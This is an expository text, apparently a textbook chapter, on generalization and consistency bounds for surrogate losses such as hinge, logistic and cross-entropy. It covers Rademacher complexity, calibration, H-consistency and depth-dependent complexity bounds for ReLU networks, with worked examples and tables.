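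1. The error rate of f is at most its expected surrogate loss, because φ is never smaller than the 0-1 loss.
2. By the uniform convergence theorem, the expected surrogate loss is at most the average on the training examples plus twice the complexity of the loss class and a confidence term.
3. By the contraction lemma, the complexity of the loss class is at most ρ times that of the scores. The labels make no difference here, since multiplying a score by +1 or -1 preserves distances.

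Together these steps show that, with probability at least 1 - δ, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ (1/n) Σ φ(y_i f(x_i)) + 2ρ·Rad_n(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where R(f) is the error rate. Bartlett and Mendelson prove this bound with slightly different constants. They also prove a version for any loss between 0 and 1, with any surrogate in the same range that is never smaller, so the idea is not limited to classification.

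The bound has the 0-1 loss on its left side and the surrogate loss on its right. Replacing the surrogate with the training error would make the bound false, as the rescaled networks show.

The hinge, logistic and exponential losses can exceed 1, so we truncate each loss φ to min{1, φ}. The truncated loss is still at least as large as the 0-1 loss, because the 0-1 loss never exceeds 1. Koltchinskii and Panchenko use this step in their proof. The truncated training loss is at most the ordinary one, so the bound remains true if we use the average loss that a training program reports. Truncation can make the bound much smaller, because an example with a loss of 20 contributes only 1 to the sum.

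For the linear classifiers with M = 10, B = 1 and 60,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.041. If training reaches an average logistic loss of 0.05, dividing by ln 2 gives 0.072. With the truncated constant of 0.72, the complexity term is 2 × 0.72 × 0.041 = 0.059. The confidence term for δ = 0.01 is 0.006, so the error rate is at most 0.072 + 0.059 + 0.006 = 0.137 with 99% probability. This does not bound the test cross-entropy, which can be much higher than the training cross-entropy if the classifier makes a few very confident mistakes.

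The guarantee also has a form that applies before training. Let f̂ minimize the average of φ on the training examples, and let h be the function in F with the lowest expected surrogate loss. The training loss of f̂ is at most that of h. Because h does not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between its training loss and its expected loss. So the error rate of f̂ is at most the lowest expected surrogate loss in the class, plus the complexity term and two confidence terms. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári state a general result of this kind and attribute it to Boucheron and colleagues. This bound is the most direct argument for minimizing a surrogate. If the class contains a function with a low expected surrogate loss, and the complexity of the class is small compared with the amount of data, then minimizing the surrogate finds a classifier with a low error rate.

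### Several classes

For K classes, the second step stays the same but the third requires Maurer's vector contraction inequality. Lei and Xie use it in their 2026 bounds for shallow networks and note that the factor √2 is unnecessary when there is only one output.

The inequality requires the Lipschitz constant of cross-entropy with respect to the whole score vector. Liu, Ng and Gu (2026), in *A Layer Separation Optimization Framework for Cross-Entropy Training in Deep Learning*, show that it is at most √2. The gradient of the loss is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Its squared length is

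(1 - p_y)² + (sum of p_k² over the wrong classes) ≤ 2(1 - p_y)²,

because the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 - p_y. The gradient therefore has a length of at most √2·(1 - p_y).

Dividing the loss by ln 2 and truncating it at 1 lowers the constant further. The truncated loss varies only where p_y is above 1/2, so its Lipschitz constant is at most √2/(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.02. Combining this with Maurer's √2 and the factor of 2 from symmetrization, we get a complexity term of

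(2/ln 2) × (1/n)·E[ max over f of Σ s_ik f_k(x_i) ],

where the sum runs over all examples and classes. The factor in front is about 2.9.

The size of the remaining expectation depends on whether the norm limit applies to the K scores jointly or separately. For linear classifiers f(x) = Wx, where W has Frobenius norm at most M, Maurer bounds the expectation by MB·√(Kn), so the complexity term is at most 2.9·MB·√(K/n). Treating the scores separately would give K in place of √K, because it would allow every row of W to have norm M. With 1,000 classes, √K is about 32.

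Other inequalities help when the class has no such joint limit. Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, measure the change in the score vector by its largest coordinate. If the loss is Lipschitz in this sense, the complexity of the loss class is at most about √K times that of the most complex single score, up to logarithmic factors. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) shows that the ramp loss of the multi-class margin is Lipschitz in this sense with constant 2/γ, because changing every score by at most ε changes the margin by at most 2ε. Cross-entropy is also Lipschitz in this sense, with constant 2, because the absolute values of its gradient's entries sum to 2(1 - p_y), which is at most 2.

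Bartlett and colleagues avoid an explicit dependence on K by using covering numbers, which count the functions needed to approximate every function in a set. For a data set with ten classes, the difference between these methods is small compared with the effect of the weight norms in a deep network.

### Margins and the ramp loss

The ramp loss turns the guarantee into a statement about margins. It is at least the 0-1 loss, but it is also 0 for every margin of γ or more and never exceeds 1. Its average on the training examples is therefore at most the share of examples with a margin below γ, which gives

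R(f) ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + (2/γ)·Rad_n(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This bound has the same form as Bartlett's 1996 theorem, but its complexity term also covers ReLU networks. A larger γ reduces the complexity term but leaves more examples with margins below γ.

The theorem requires γ to be fixed in advance, but Koltchinskii and Panchenko extend it to all γ between 0 and 1 at once. They apply the method described earlier for norm limits to γ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This again at most doubles the complexity term, and it adds √(ln(log₂(2/γ))/n), which is only 0.014 for γ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples.

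Rescaling the weights no longer improves the bound. If we multiply the last matrix by 10, the margins and the norm limit that the network requires both grow tenfold, so the ratio of complexity to margin stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that if a bound contained the margin but not the norms, anyone could scale up the last layer until the margins were enormous and then claim nearly perfect generalization for a network whose predictions had not changed.

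For linear classifiers with norm 1 and inputs of norm at most 1, the complexity term is 2/(γ√n). Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, determine how far one can improve on this. If every training example has a margin of at least γ, their bound on the error rate is a constant times

ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n.

With γ²n = 100, the first term is 0.056 times the unspecified constant, compared with 0.2 for the Rademacher bound. More importantly, the first term falls almost in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. A lower bound by Grønlund and colleagues shows that this rate is the best possible up to constants. The advantage disappears if a fixed share of the examples has a margin below γ, because the Rademacher bound's 1/√n rate is then already optimal.

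### Which surrogate gives the smallest bound

Of all the surrogates the guarantee covers, a ramp loss always makes the right side of the bound smallest. Let φ be any non-negative loss of the margin m that is never smaller than the 0-1 loss and has a Lipschitz constant of ρ. Then φ(m) is at least 1 for every m ≤ 0. It cannot fall faster than ρ per unit of margin, so φ(m) ≥ 1 - ρm for every positive m. Hence φ is nowhere smaller than the ramp loss with γ = 1/ρ, which has the same Lipschitz constant. Replacing φ with this ramp loss leaves the complexity term unchanged and cannot increase the training loss.

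Suppose a linear classifier has a weight vector of norm 1 and a margin of exactly 0.1 on all 10,000 training examples, and B = 1. The complexity of linear predictors with norm at most M is at most M/100. Multiplying the weight vector by M > 0 changes the margins to 0.1M but not the predictions, so the table uses the M that minimizes each bound. The table leaves out the confidence term, which is 0.015 for δ = 0.01.

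| Loss | Best M | Training loss | Complexity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp with γ = 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hinge | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logistic, truncated | 22 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Exponential, truncated | 16 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Logistic, with its full constant of 1.44 | 14 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The hinge loss does as well as the ramp loss because it reaches zero at a margin of 1. Logistic loss never reaches zero, so reducing the training loss further always requires larger weights, which increase the complexity term. With the logistic loss's full Lipschitz constant, the sum of the two terms is log₂(1 + e^(-0.1M)) + 0.029M, which is lowest when e^(0.1M) = 4, at M of about 14. All five rows describe the same classifier with the same error rate, and only the quality of the bound differs.

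So the guarantee gives no particular reason to choose logistic loss or cross-entropy, and by its standard the ramp loss is better than either. The reasons for training with them are computational. The ramp loss is flat for negative margins, so a misclassified example has no gradient, and a steep ramp has the same difficulties as the 0-1 loss. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) discusses losses with Lipschitz constant L that approximate the 0-1 loss more closely as L grows. It cites a 2011 result that, under a cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can approximately minimize one such loss in time polynomial in L.

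Hinge and logistic loss are convex functions of the score, which makes them easy to minimize for linear classifiers. Training a deep network is not a convex problem with any of these losses, but cross-entropy still has a useful gradient on every misclassified example.

The guarantee holds for every function in the class, so the bound can use a different loss from the one used in training. For example, one can train a network with cross-entropy and then calculate the bound by applying the ramp loss to its margins.

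The guarantee does support minimizing a surrogate loss while keeping the weights small. The soft-margin support vector machine closely follows this approach by minimizing the squared norm of the weight vector plus a multiple of the total hinge loss, as Larsen and Schalburg describe. Cross-entropy training with weight decay is the equivalent for networks. A low loss alone is not enough, because scaling up the weights of a network that classifies every training example correctly can make its cross-entropy arbitrarily small. For this reason, Neyshabur and colleagues compare networks by their norms relative to their margins.

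The guarantee is also weak when the labels are noisy. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári give an example with a single possible input, whose label is +1 with probability 0.7 and -1 otherwise. The best classifier predicts +1 and has an error rate of 0.3, but the lowest possible expected loss is 0.6 for hinge loss and 0.88 for logistic loss divided by ln 2. Even with unlimited data, the guarantee that applies before training therefore cannot give an error bound below 0.6 for hinge loss or 0.88 for logistic loss. Minimizing either expected loss still gives the best classifier, because the resulting score is positive. The proof that minimizing the loss gives the best classifier relies on a different property of the loss, called calibration.

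## When minimizing a surrogate loss gives the best classifier

Suppose the labels are fully predictable from the inputs, except that a random process flips 10% of them. The best classifier then has an error rate of 10%. The expected logistic loss is lowest when every score has size ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and the sign of the more likely label. Its value is then

-0.9 ln 0.9 - 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The previous section's guarantee relies on domination, the fact that the loss divided by ln 2 is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so here it only limits the error rate to 0.325/0.693, or 47%.

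A ramp loss with γ = 2.2 would give the correct figure of 10% for these scores. But we can only apply it after training, so it does not explain why minimizing logistic loss should produce scores with the right signs.

### The best score at a single input

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, approach this question one input at a time. Let η be the probability that the label of a given input is +1. A score of a at this input has the expected loss

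C(a) = ηφ(a) + (1 - η)φ(-a).

The loss φ is calibrated if, for every η other than 1/2, scores that are zero or have the wrong sign cannot bring C(a) arbitrarily close to its infimum. A score with C(a) close enough to the infimum must then have the right sign. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a negative derivative at 0. The slope of C at a = 0 is (2η - 1)φ'(0), so a small step from 0 toward the more likely label reduces the expected loss.

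Hinge, logistic and exponential loss all meet this condition, but a loss can dominate the 0-1 loss without meeting it. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(-2m) for margins m ≤ 0 and e^(-m) for positive margins. It is convex, decreasing and never smaller than the 0-1 loss, but it has a kink at 0, so for every η between 1/3 and 2/3 the score that minimizes the expected loss is exactly 0, which favors neither label.

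With more than two classes, minimizing even the hinge loss can fail to give the best classifier. For a multi-class margin m, the hinge loss is max{0, 1 - m}, which is still at least as large as the 0-1 loss. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári note that it is consistent when the most likely class has a probability of at least 1/2, but not in general. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Equal scores give a loss of 1 for every label. Raising the first score by t, for t up to 1, changes the expected loss to 0.4(1 - t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t, so the expected loss is lowest when the scores are equal. Cross-entropy does not have this problem, because its expected value is lowest when the softmax probabilities match the true ones.

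### From excess loss to excess error

Calibration says what happens in the limit. To find out how close to the minimum one has to get, Bartlett and colleagues define the ψ-transform of a loss. For a convex, calibrated loss it is

ψ(θ) = φ(0) - C*((1 + θ)/2),

where C*(η) is the lowest possible value of C(a). If the probabilities of the two labels differ by θ, then ψ(θ) is the least extra loss that results from a score with the wrong sign. Let R* and R_φ* be the lowest error rate and the lowest surrogate risk of any function at all. Then every f satisfies

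ψ(R(f) - R*) ≤ R_φ(f) - R_φ*.

The proof has three steps:

1. Predicting the less likely label at an input raises the probability of an error there by |2η - 1|. The excess error R(f) - R* is therefore the average of a quantity that equals |2η - 1| where f has the wrong sign and 0 elsewhere.
2. Since ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, Jensen's inequality shows that ψ of this average is at most the average of ψ(|2η - 1|) over the same inputs, again counting 0 elsewhere.
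3. At each input where f has the wrong sign, its expected loss is at least ψ(|2η - 1|) above the minimum. Elsewhere it is at least 0 above the minimum. The average in step 2 is therefore at most the excess surrogate risk.

For logistic loss, φ(0) = ln 2, the best score is ln(η/(1 - η)), and C*(η) is the entropy -η ln η - (1 - η) ln(1 - η). Substituting η = (1 + θ)/2 gives

ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 - θ) ln(1 - θ)].

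This function and its first derivative are 0 at θ = 0, and its second derivative is 1/(1 - θ²), which is at least 1. So ψ(θ) ≥ θ²/2, and

R(f) - R* ≤ √(2(R_φ(f) - R_φ*)).

An excess logistic risk of 0.005 nats therefore implies at most 10 percentage points of excess error. In the example with 10% label noise, a classifier with a logistic risk of 0.330 nats has an error rate of at most 20%, whereas the bound from domination is 48%.

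The table compares four losses. The second column applies domination to the best possible scores under 10% label noise.

| Loss | Error bound from domination | ψ(θ) | Excess error allowed by an excess risk of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 20% | θ | 0.5 points |
| Squared hinge | 36% | θ² | 7 points |
| Logistic | 47% | at least θ²/2 | 10 points |
| Exponential | 60% | 1 - √(1 - θ²) | 10 points |

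The square root in the logistic bound comes from inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. If η = 0.55 everywhere and every score is slightly below 0, the excess error is 10 percentage points, but the excess logistic risk is only 0.005.

The label-noise example has no inputs with η near 1/2. Each wrong sign adds 0.8 to the probability of an error and at least ψ(0.8) = 0.368 to the expected loss. The excess error is therefore at most 0.8/0.368 ≈ 2.2 times the excess risk, so an excess risk of 0.005 nats means at most 1.1 percentage points of excess error. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version, in which the exponent on the excess risk rises from 1/2 toward 1 as such inputs become rarer. With no label noise, the same calculation gives R(f) ≤ R_φ(f)/ln 2, which is the bound from domination.

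Ávila Pires and Szepesvári point out that the linear ψ of the hinge loss would make its classifiers improve faster with more data only if the excess risks of all the losses fell at the same rate. With little label noise, the excess risk of a strictly convex loss can fall faster.

### When the class cannot reach the minimum

The ψ-transform measures excess risk relative to the minimum over all functions, and a norm-limited network may be unable to get close to that minimum. In the label-noise example, the best scores are 2.2 and -2.2. A network with Lipschitz constant L can produce both only at inputs at least 4.4/L apart.

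In a restricted class, the function with the lowest surrogate risk can be a very poor classifier. Consider the linear classifiers f(x) = wx on the number line, with no offset. Suppose 90% of the inputs are at x = 1 with label +1, and the other 10% are at x = 20 with label -1. Every positive w has an error rate of 10% and every negative w has one of 90%. The expected logistic loss is

0.9 ln(1 + e^(-w)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(20w)).

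The slope of the logistic risk at w = 0 is -0.45 + 1 = 0.55, so the minimum is at a negative w, about -0.06. Minimizing this risk therefore gives a classifier with an error rate of 90%, however much data there is. Minimizing the hinge loss gives w = -0.05 and the same classifier. The bound from domination still holds, since a logistic risk of 0.678 only limits the error rate to 98%.

Tight norm limits can have a similar effect by keeping all scores close to 0. Logistic loss is then approximately ln 2 - m/2, where m is the margin, so minimizing it amounts to maximizing the average margin. A few inputs with large norms can determine that average.

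*Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2024) studies constraints, such as fairness rules, on which sets of inputs a classifier may label +1. It proves that if scores are otherwise unrestricted, hinge losses are the only surrogates that always lead to the best permitted classifier.

The ψ-transform helps explain why. Suppose a classifier must make the same prediction for two groups. The first group makes up 90% of the population and has label +1 with probability 0.6, while the second always has label -1. Predicting +1 for everyone gives an error rate of 46%, and predicting -1 gives 54%. With logistic loss, the wrong sign adds 0.9 × ψ(0.2) = 0.018 to the risk for the first group and 0.1 × ψ(1) = 0.069 for the second, so minimization gives -1. With hinge loss, it adds 0.18 and 0.10, the same amounts it adds to the error rate, so minimization gives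 +1. If the constraint also restricts the form of the function, Kitagawa and colleagues show that hinge loss loses its guarantee too, as it does in the linear example.

### H-consistency bounds

In 2022, Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced H-consistency bounds, which compare a function with the best one in its own class. (H is their symbol for the class, called F here.) Let R*(F) and R_φ*(F) be the lowest error rate and the lowest surrogate risk in F. The bounds have the form

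R(f) - R*(F) + M(F) ≤ Γ( R_φ(f) - R_φ*(F) + M_φ(F) ),

where Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. M(F) and M_φ(F) are the minimizability gaps for the 0-1 loss and the surrogate. To calculate a gap, find the lowest expected loss that the class can reach at each input separately, average these values over the inputs, and subtract the average from the lowest risk of any single function in the class. The gap is zero if one function can be best at every input at once.

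In the linear example, a large positive w brings the logistic loss at x = 1 close to 0, and a large negative w does the same at x = 20. No single w does both, so M_φ(F) is the full 0.678. The bound then limits the trained classifier's error rate to 99.6%, while the actual rate is 90%.

Many of these theorems assume that the function class can produce every possible score at any single input. The lowest expected loss at each input is then the same as for unrestricted functions, so both sides of the bound measure excess loss relative to the best of all functions. For binary classification, the bound reduces to the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues. The new notation separates the loss that training can reduce from the loss that the function class makes unavoidable, but it does not give a smaller bound in this case.

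Bounding excess error by excess risk is more useful when the class limits the size of the scores, as weight norms do. Suppose that scores must lie between -0.1 and 0.1, and that the class contains the function that is best at every input under 10% label noise. This function has a logistic risk of 0.654, for which domination gives an error bound of 94%. But the expected loss of a score with the wrong sign is at least 0.039 nats higher than that of the best available score, so the function with the lowest risk must have an error rate of 10%. The excess error is at most about 21 times the excess risk, compared with 2.2 times for unrestricted scores, so small scores require much more precise minimization for the same guarantee.

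*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) brings this work together and extends it to classes with bounded scores. It gives explicit results for linear classifiers and one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with bounded weights, and general tools for cross-entropy and other multi-class losses. It replaces case-by-case proofs with a function that serves as ψ for a given loss and class. The minimizability gap remains a difficulty, which Zhong says "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize" because it depends on the class and the unknown distribution.

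When the gaps vanish, *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* proves that the excess error for cross-entropy with K classes is at most √(2 × excess risk) for any K, the same bound as for two-class logistic loss. The result covers a family of related losses. For the mean absolute error, 1 - p_y, the bound is K times the excess risk, which is linear but weak for large K. Generalized cross-entropy lies between the two, and its version with loss 2(1 - √p_y) has the bound √(2√K × excess risk).

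The same paper trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, with each loss. The sum-exponential loss adds up e^(f_k - f_y) over the wrong classes k, and its bound has the same form as cross-entropy's. The table shows test accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-exponential | 87.4% | 57.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 92.6% | 70.9% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 92.0% | 69.9% |
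| Mean absolute error | 90.4% | 9.0% |

The paper attributes the ranking to the factors of K and to differences in the minimizability gaps, which it compares using upper bounds. The accuracies fit this explanation but don't rule out others. For example, mean absolute error is hard to optimize with deep networks, which could account for much of its sharp drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100.

### Smooth losses with a linear rate

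The usual smooth losses have a square root in their bounds because they curve at 0. For small θ, the expected loss near a = 0 is approximately φ(0) + θφ'(0)a + φ''(0)a²/2. Minimizing this over a gives

ψ(θ) ≈ θ²·φ'(0)²/(2φ''(0)),

which is θ²/2 for logistic loss. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves that the square-root rate is exact for smooth losses, both for two classes and for common multi-class losses. The theorem requires φ''(0) to be positive.

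*Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) constructs convex losses that are smooth and have a linear surrogate regret bound for every prediction problem with finitely many possible answers. Researchers had widely believed that a convex loss could not have both properties. The method needs a specially designed rule for turning scores into predictions.

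Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give explicit formulas that work with the usual rule of choosing the highest score. One of their losses equals 2 - m for margins up to 1 and e^(1 - m) for larger margins. The pieces meet with the same slope, so the loss is smooth, but it has no curvature at 0. Choosing the score a = 1 shows that C*((1 + θ)/2) ≤ φ(0) - θ. Hence ψ(θ) ≥ θ, and the excess error is at most the excess risk, as for hinge loss. If the straight part around 0 covers only margins from -τ to τ, the excess error is at most 1/τ times the excess risk, so a very short straight part gives little benefit.

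Mohri and Zhong also extend the linear bound to several classes. On CIFAR-10 with label noise that depended on the image, their loss outperformed cross-entropy by 2.6%.

### What domination and calibration each guarantee

Domination bounds the error rate of a particular trained network using only the training loss and a complexity bound, even if the class contains no good classifier. Calibration instead concerns whether a loss is a sensible objective. If the loss is calibrated, the class is rich enough, and training approaches the lowest possible surrogate risk, the error rate also approaches its lowest possible value. This usually doesn't give a numerical bound for a trained network, because the lowest possible surrogate risk is unknown.

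Bartlett and colleagues prove that some multiple of every calibrated loss dominates the 0-1 loss, so there is no need to choose between the two properties. Which property gives the better bound depends on how noisy the labels are. If the lowest possible logistic risk is 0 and a classifier's risk is 0.05, domination limits its error rate to 7%, while the general square-root bound limits it to 32%. With 10% label noise and a risk of 0.330, the limits are 48% and 20%, respectively.

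The square root also means that calibration bounds need a lot of data to guarantee a small excess error. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* uses Rademacher complexity to bound the excess surrogate risk after training by four times the complexity of the loss class plus a confidence term. For the linear classifiers with M = 10, B = 1 and 60,000 examples, four times the complexity is at most 0.163. For logistic loss, this gives a bound of 57 points on the excess error, even without the confidence term and the minimizability gap. Reducing the bound to 10 points would take 64 million examples. Hinge loss or the linear-core loss above would give 16 points with the original 60,000, because both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a linear bound.

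## Bounding a ReLU network layer by layer

For linear predictors, the complexity term in the guarantee comes from the bound MB/√n. For a deep network, we need a similar bound for a composition of matrices and ReLUs. The standard method is peeling, which bounds the complexity of a D-layer network by that of a (D-1)-layer network and repeats this until only the inputs are left. The review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* uses peeling for its norm-based bounds.

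Let F_D be the class of D-layer ReLU networks that output a single score and whose weight matrices satisfy ‖W_j‖_F ≤ M_j, and let M = M_1 × ... × M_D. As before, every input has norm at most B.

### Removing one layer

The last matrix W_D of such a network is a single row. If g(x) is the vector that enters the last ReLU, the score is W_D·σ(g(x)). For given signs, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

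Σ s_i f(x_i) = W_D·Σ s_i σ(g(x_i)) ≤ M_D ‖Σ s_i σ(g(x_i))‖,

just as for a linear predictor. We now have to bound the length of a vector with one entry per neuron.

Write g(x) = W u(x), where W is the matrix W_{D-1} and u(x) is the output of the layers below it. Each row w_j of W holds the incoming weights of one neuron. Because the ReLU is positively homogeneous, σ(w_j·u(x)) equals ‖w_j‖ times σ(v_j·u(x)), where v_j is the unit vector in the direction of w_j. Therefore

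‖Σ s_i σ(W u(x_i))‖² = Σ_j ‖w_j‖² a_j², where a_j = Σ_i s_i σ(v_j·u(x_i)).

The numbers a_j depend only on the directions of the rows, and the squared lengths ‖w_j‖² add up to at most M_{D-1}². The sum is therefore largest when the neuron with the largest a_j² gets all of the weight. For example, suppose there are two neurons with a_1 = 5 and a_2 = 2, and the limit is 1. Splitting the squared norm equally gives 12.5 + 2 = 14.5, but spending all of it on the first neuron gives 25. So the maximum over a matrix is really a maximum over one neuron:

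max over W of ‖Σ s_i σ(W u(x_i))‖ = M_{D-1} × max over v of |Σ s_i σ(v·u(x_i))|,

where v ranges over vectors of norm at most 1. The width h has dropped out.

It remains to remove the ReLU. As before, dropping the absolute value costs a factor of 2. The contraction lemma then removes the ReLU, and Cauchy-Schwarz removes v:

E max |Σ s_i σ(v·u(x_i))| ≤ 2·E max v·(Σ s_i u(x_i)) = 2·E max ‖Σ s_i u(x_i)‖.

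The matrix W_{D-1} and its ReLU are gone, at a cost of 2M_{D-1}. Since u(x) is itself the output of a ReLU layer, the same steps apply again. After D - 1 rounds only E‖Σ s_i x_i‖ is left, which is at most B√n, and so

Rad_S(F_D) ≤ 2^(D-1)·B·M/√n.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) proved a bound of this kind for a family of norms in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*. For the Frobenius norm, their bound has an additional factor of √2 and uses the definition of Rademacher complexity that includes an absolute value. Golowich and colleagues quote the bound with the simpler factor 2^D and an unspecified constant.

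The single-neuron step depends on the choice of norm. If M_j limited the Euclidean norm of each row separately, every neuron's weight vector could point in the best direction with norm M_j. Each hidden layer would then contribute another factor of √h, which is 32 at a width of 1,024. The general theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues contains this factor.

### Where the factor of 2 comes from

The 2^D factor is a serious problem because it remains even if every matrix has a Frobenius norm of 1. For 20 layers, it is about a million.

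Activations with σ(-z) = -σ(z), such as the hyperbolic tangent, avoid the problem. Reversing the sign of v then reverses the neuron's output, so the class already contains the negative of every function in it, and the absolute value adds no factor of 2. Neyshabur and colleagues use this to prove a bound without 2^D for such activations when the absolute values of the weights into each neuron have a bounded sum. The ReLU lacks this symmetry because its output is never negative.

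They also show that this kind of induction cannot avoid exponential growth for ReLU networks. Their example has three inputs and a class containing two functions, with values (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and all their weighted averages. Over random signs, the largest |Σ s_i f(x_i)| in this class averages 1.5. A neuron in the next layer can take half the difference of the two functions, which is (0.5, -0.5, 0), and the ReLU turns this into (0.5, 0, 0). Adding this function to the class raises the average to 1.625, even though the absolute values of the neuron's weights sum to only 1.

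So a proof for an arbitrary class that bounds each layer's expected maximum by a multiple of the previous layer's needs a factor of at least 1.08 here. This is well below 2 but still compounds with depth. The example concerns only the method of proof and doesn't show whether the complexity of actual deep networks grows this way.

### Peeling inside an exponential

Golowich and colleagues kept the peeling steps but applied them to a different quantity. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

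n·Rad_S(F_D) ≤ (1/λ) ln E[ max over f of e^(λ Σ s_i f(x_i)) ].

If removing a layer doubles the expectation on the right, the logarithm turns that factor of 2 into an added term of (ln 2)/λ. Removing ten layers then adds 10(ln 2)/λ to the bound instead of multiplying it by 1,024.

The proof needs a version of the one-layer step that works inside the exponential. For every c > 0,

E max e^(c‖Σ s_i σ(W u(x_i))‖) ≤ 2·E max e^(cM_j‖Σ s_i u(x_i)‖),

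where the maximum on the left is over u and all matrices W with Frobenius norm at most M_j. The steps are almost the same as before:

1. The exponential is an increasing function, so the maximum over W again reduces to a single neuron of norm M_j.
2. Since e^|a| ≤ e^a + e^(-a), and the signs are symmetric, we can drop the absolute value in exchange for a factor of 2 in front of the expectation.
3. A contraction inequality removes the ReLU inside the exponential, with no further factor.
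4. Cauchy-Schwarz removes the neuron's weight vector.

We must drop the absolute value before applying the contraction. The classical Ledoux–Talagrand inequality for absolute values, which *Causal Q-Aggregation for CATE Model Selection* (2023) restates, has a factor of 2 inside the convex function. Using it here would change c to 2c at every layer and bring back the factor 2^D.

Step 3 is the technical core. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* give the inequality without proof, because the known proofs for general Lipschitz functions need a complicated case analysis. For the ReLU, four short cases are enough. Let G be an increasing convex function, such as the exponential, and fix every sign except s_1. Each choice of weights then gives two numbers: the rest of the sum, t, and the input z to the ReLU on the first example. Let P be the maximum of G(t + z) over all choices of weights, and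 Q the maximum of G(t - z). Averaging over s_1, we have to show that any two choices (t, z) and (t', z') satisfy

G(t + σ(z)) + G(t' - σ(z')) ≤ P + Q.

- If z and z' are both non-negative, the ReLU changes nothing, and the two terms are at most P and Q.
- If only z' is negative, the first term is still at most P. The second is G(t'), which is at most G(t' - z') and hence at most Q.
- If only z is negative, the first term is G(t) ≤ G(t - z) ≤ Q, and the second is G(t' - z') ≤ G(t' + z') ≤ P.
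- If both are negative, the terms are G(t) and G(t'). By convexity, G(t) is at most the average of G(t + z) and G(t - z), so it is at most (P + Q)/2. The same holds for G(t').

Repeating this for the other examples removes all n ReLUs.

### Controlling the random sum

After peeling every layer, we have

n·Rad_S(F_D) ≤ (1/λ) ln( 2^D·E e^(λZ) ), where Z = M‖Σ s_i x_i‖.

(Only D - 1 layers have a ReLU to remove, so 2^(D-1) would suffice, but the published theorem uses 2^D.) The right-hand side no longer contains the network. Z is M times the distance between the start and end of a random walk with n steps of length at most B, so the mean of Z is at most MB√n.

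We also need to know that Z rarely strays far above its mean. Reveal the signs one at a time and track the expected value of Z given the signs so far. Changing s_i moves Z by at most 2M‖x_i‖, so the two possible updates at step i differ by at most 2MB. Hoeffding's lemma states that a random quantity X with mean zero, confined to an interval of length r, satisfies E e^(λX) ≤ e^(λ²r²/8). With r = 2MB, each step contributes a factor of at most e^(λ²M²B²/2), and n steps give

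E e^(λ(Z - E Z)) ≤ e^(λ²M²B²n/2).

Substituting this into the bound leaves three terms:

n·Rad_S(F_D) ≤ (D ln 2)/λ + λM²B²n/2 + MB√n.

The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(2 ln 2·D)/(MB√n). Dividing by n gives the theorem of Golowich and colleagues:

Rad_S(F_D) ≤ B(√(2 ln 2·D) + 1)·M/√n.

The depth now appears explicitly only through its square root. This term has the same form as the bound in Massart's lemma, which limits the complexity of N functions to √(2 ln N/n). Setting N = 2^D gives √(2 ln 2·D/n), the same expression without B and M. The two match because every absolute value is the larger of two signed sums, so D layers amount to a choice among 2^D combinations of signs. The largest of 2^D random quantities with Gaussian-like tails is typically at most about 1.2√D standard deviations above the mean.

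A function that grows faster than the exponential would reduce the effect of the 2^D factor further. Golowich and colleagues considered using one, but the proof also requires bounding the expected value of that function at ‖Σ s_i x_i‖, which becomes difficult.

*Deep learning theory lecture notes* describe a refinement, due to Ziwei Ji, that helps when the inputs point in many different directions. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs. The refined bound replaces B√n(√(2 ln 2·D) + 1) with roughly

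‖X‖_F + ‖X‖·√(128 ln 2·D),

where ‖X‖ is the spectral norm. The constant under the root is 64 times as large, so the refinement helps only if ‖X‖ is less than an eighth of ‖X‖_F. If the inputs all have norm B and spread evenly over 1,000 directions, ‖X‖ is about ‖X‖_F/32. For ten layers the factor next to BM/√n then falls from 4.7 to 1.9.

### One limit for the whole network

The theorem limits each layer's norm separately, but for ReLU networks only the product of the norms matters. We can rescale the layers of any network so that their Frobenius norms are all equal, without changing the function or the product. The bound therefore holds for every network whose norms multiply to at most M, however unevenly the norms are distributed across layers. To apply the bound after training, we only need to use the doubling method described earlier on M, instead of on D separate limits.

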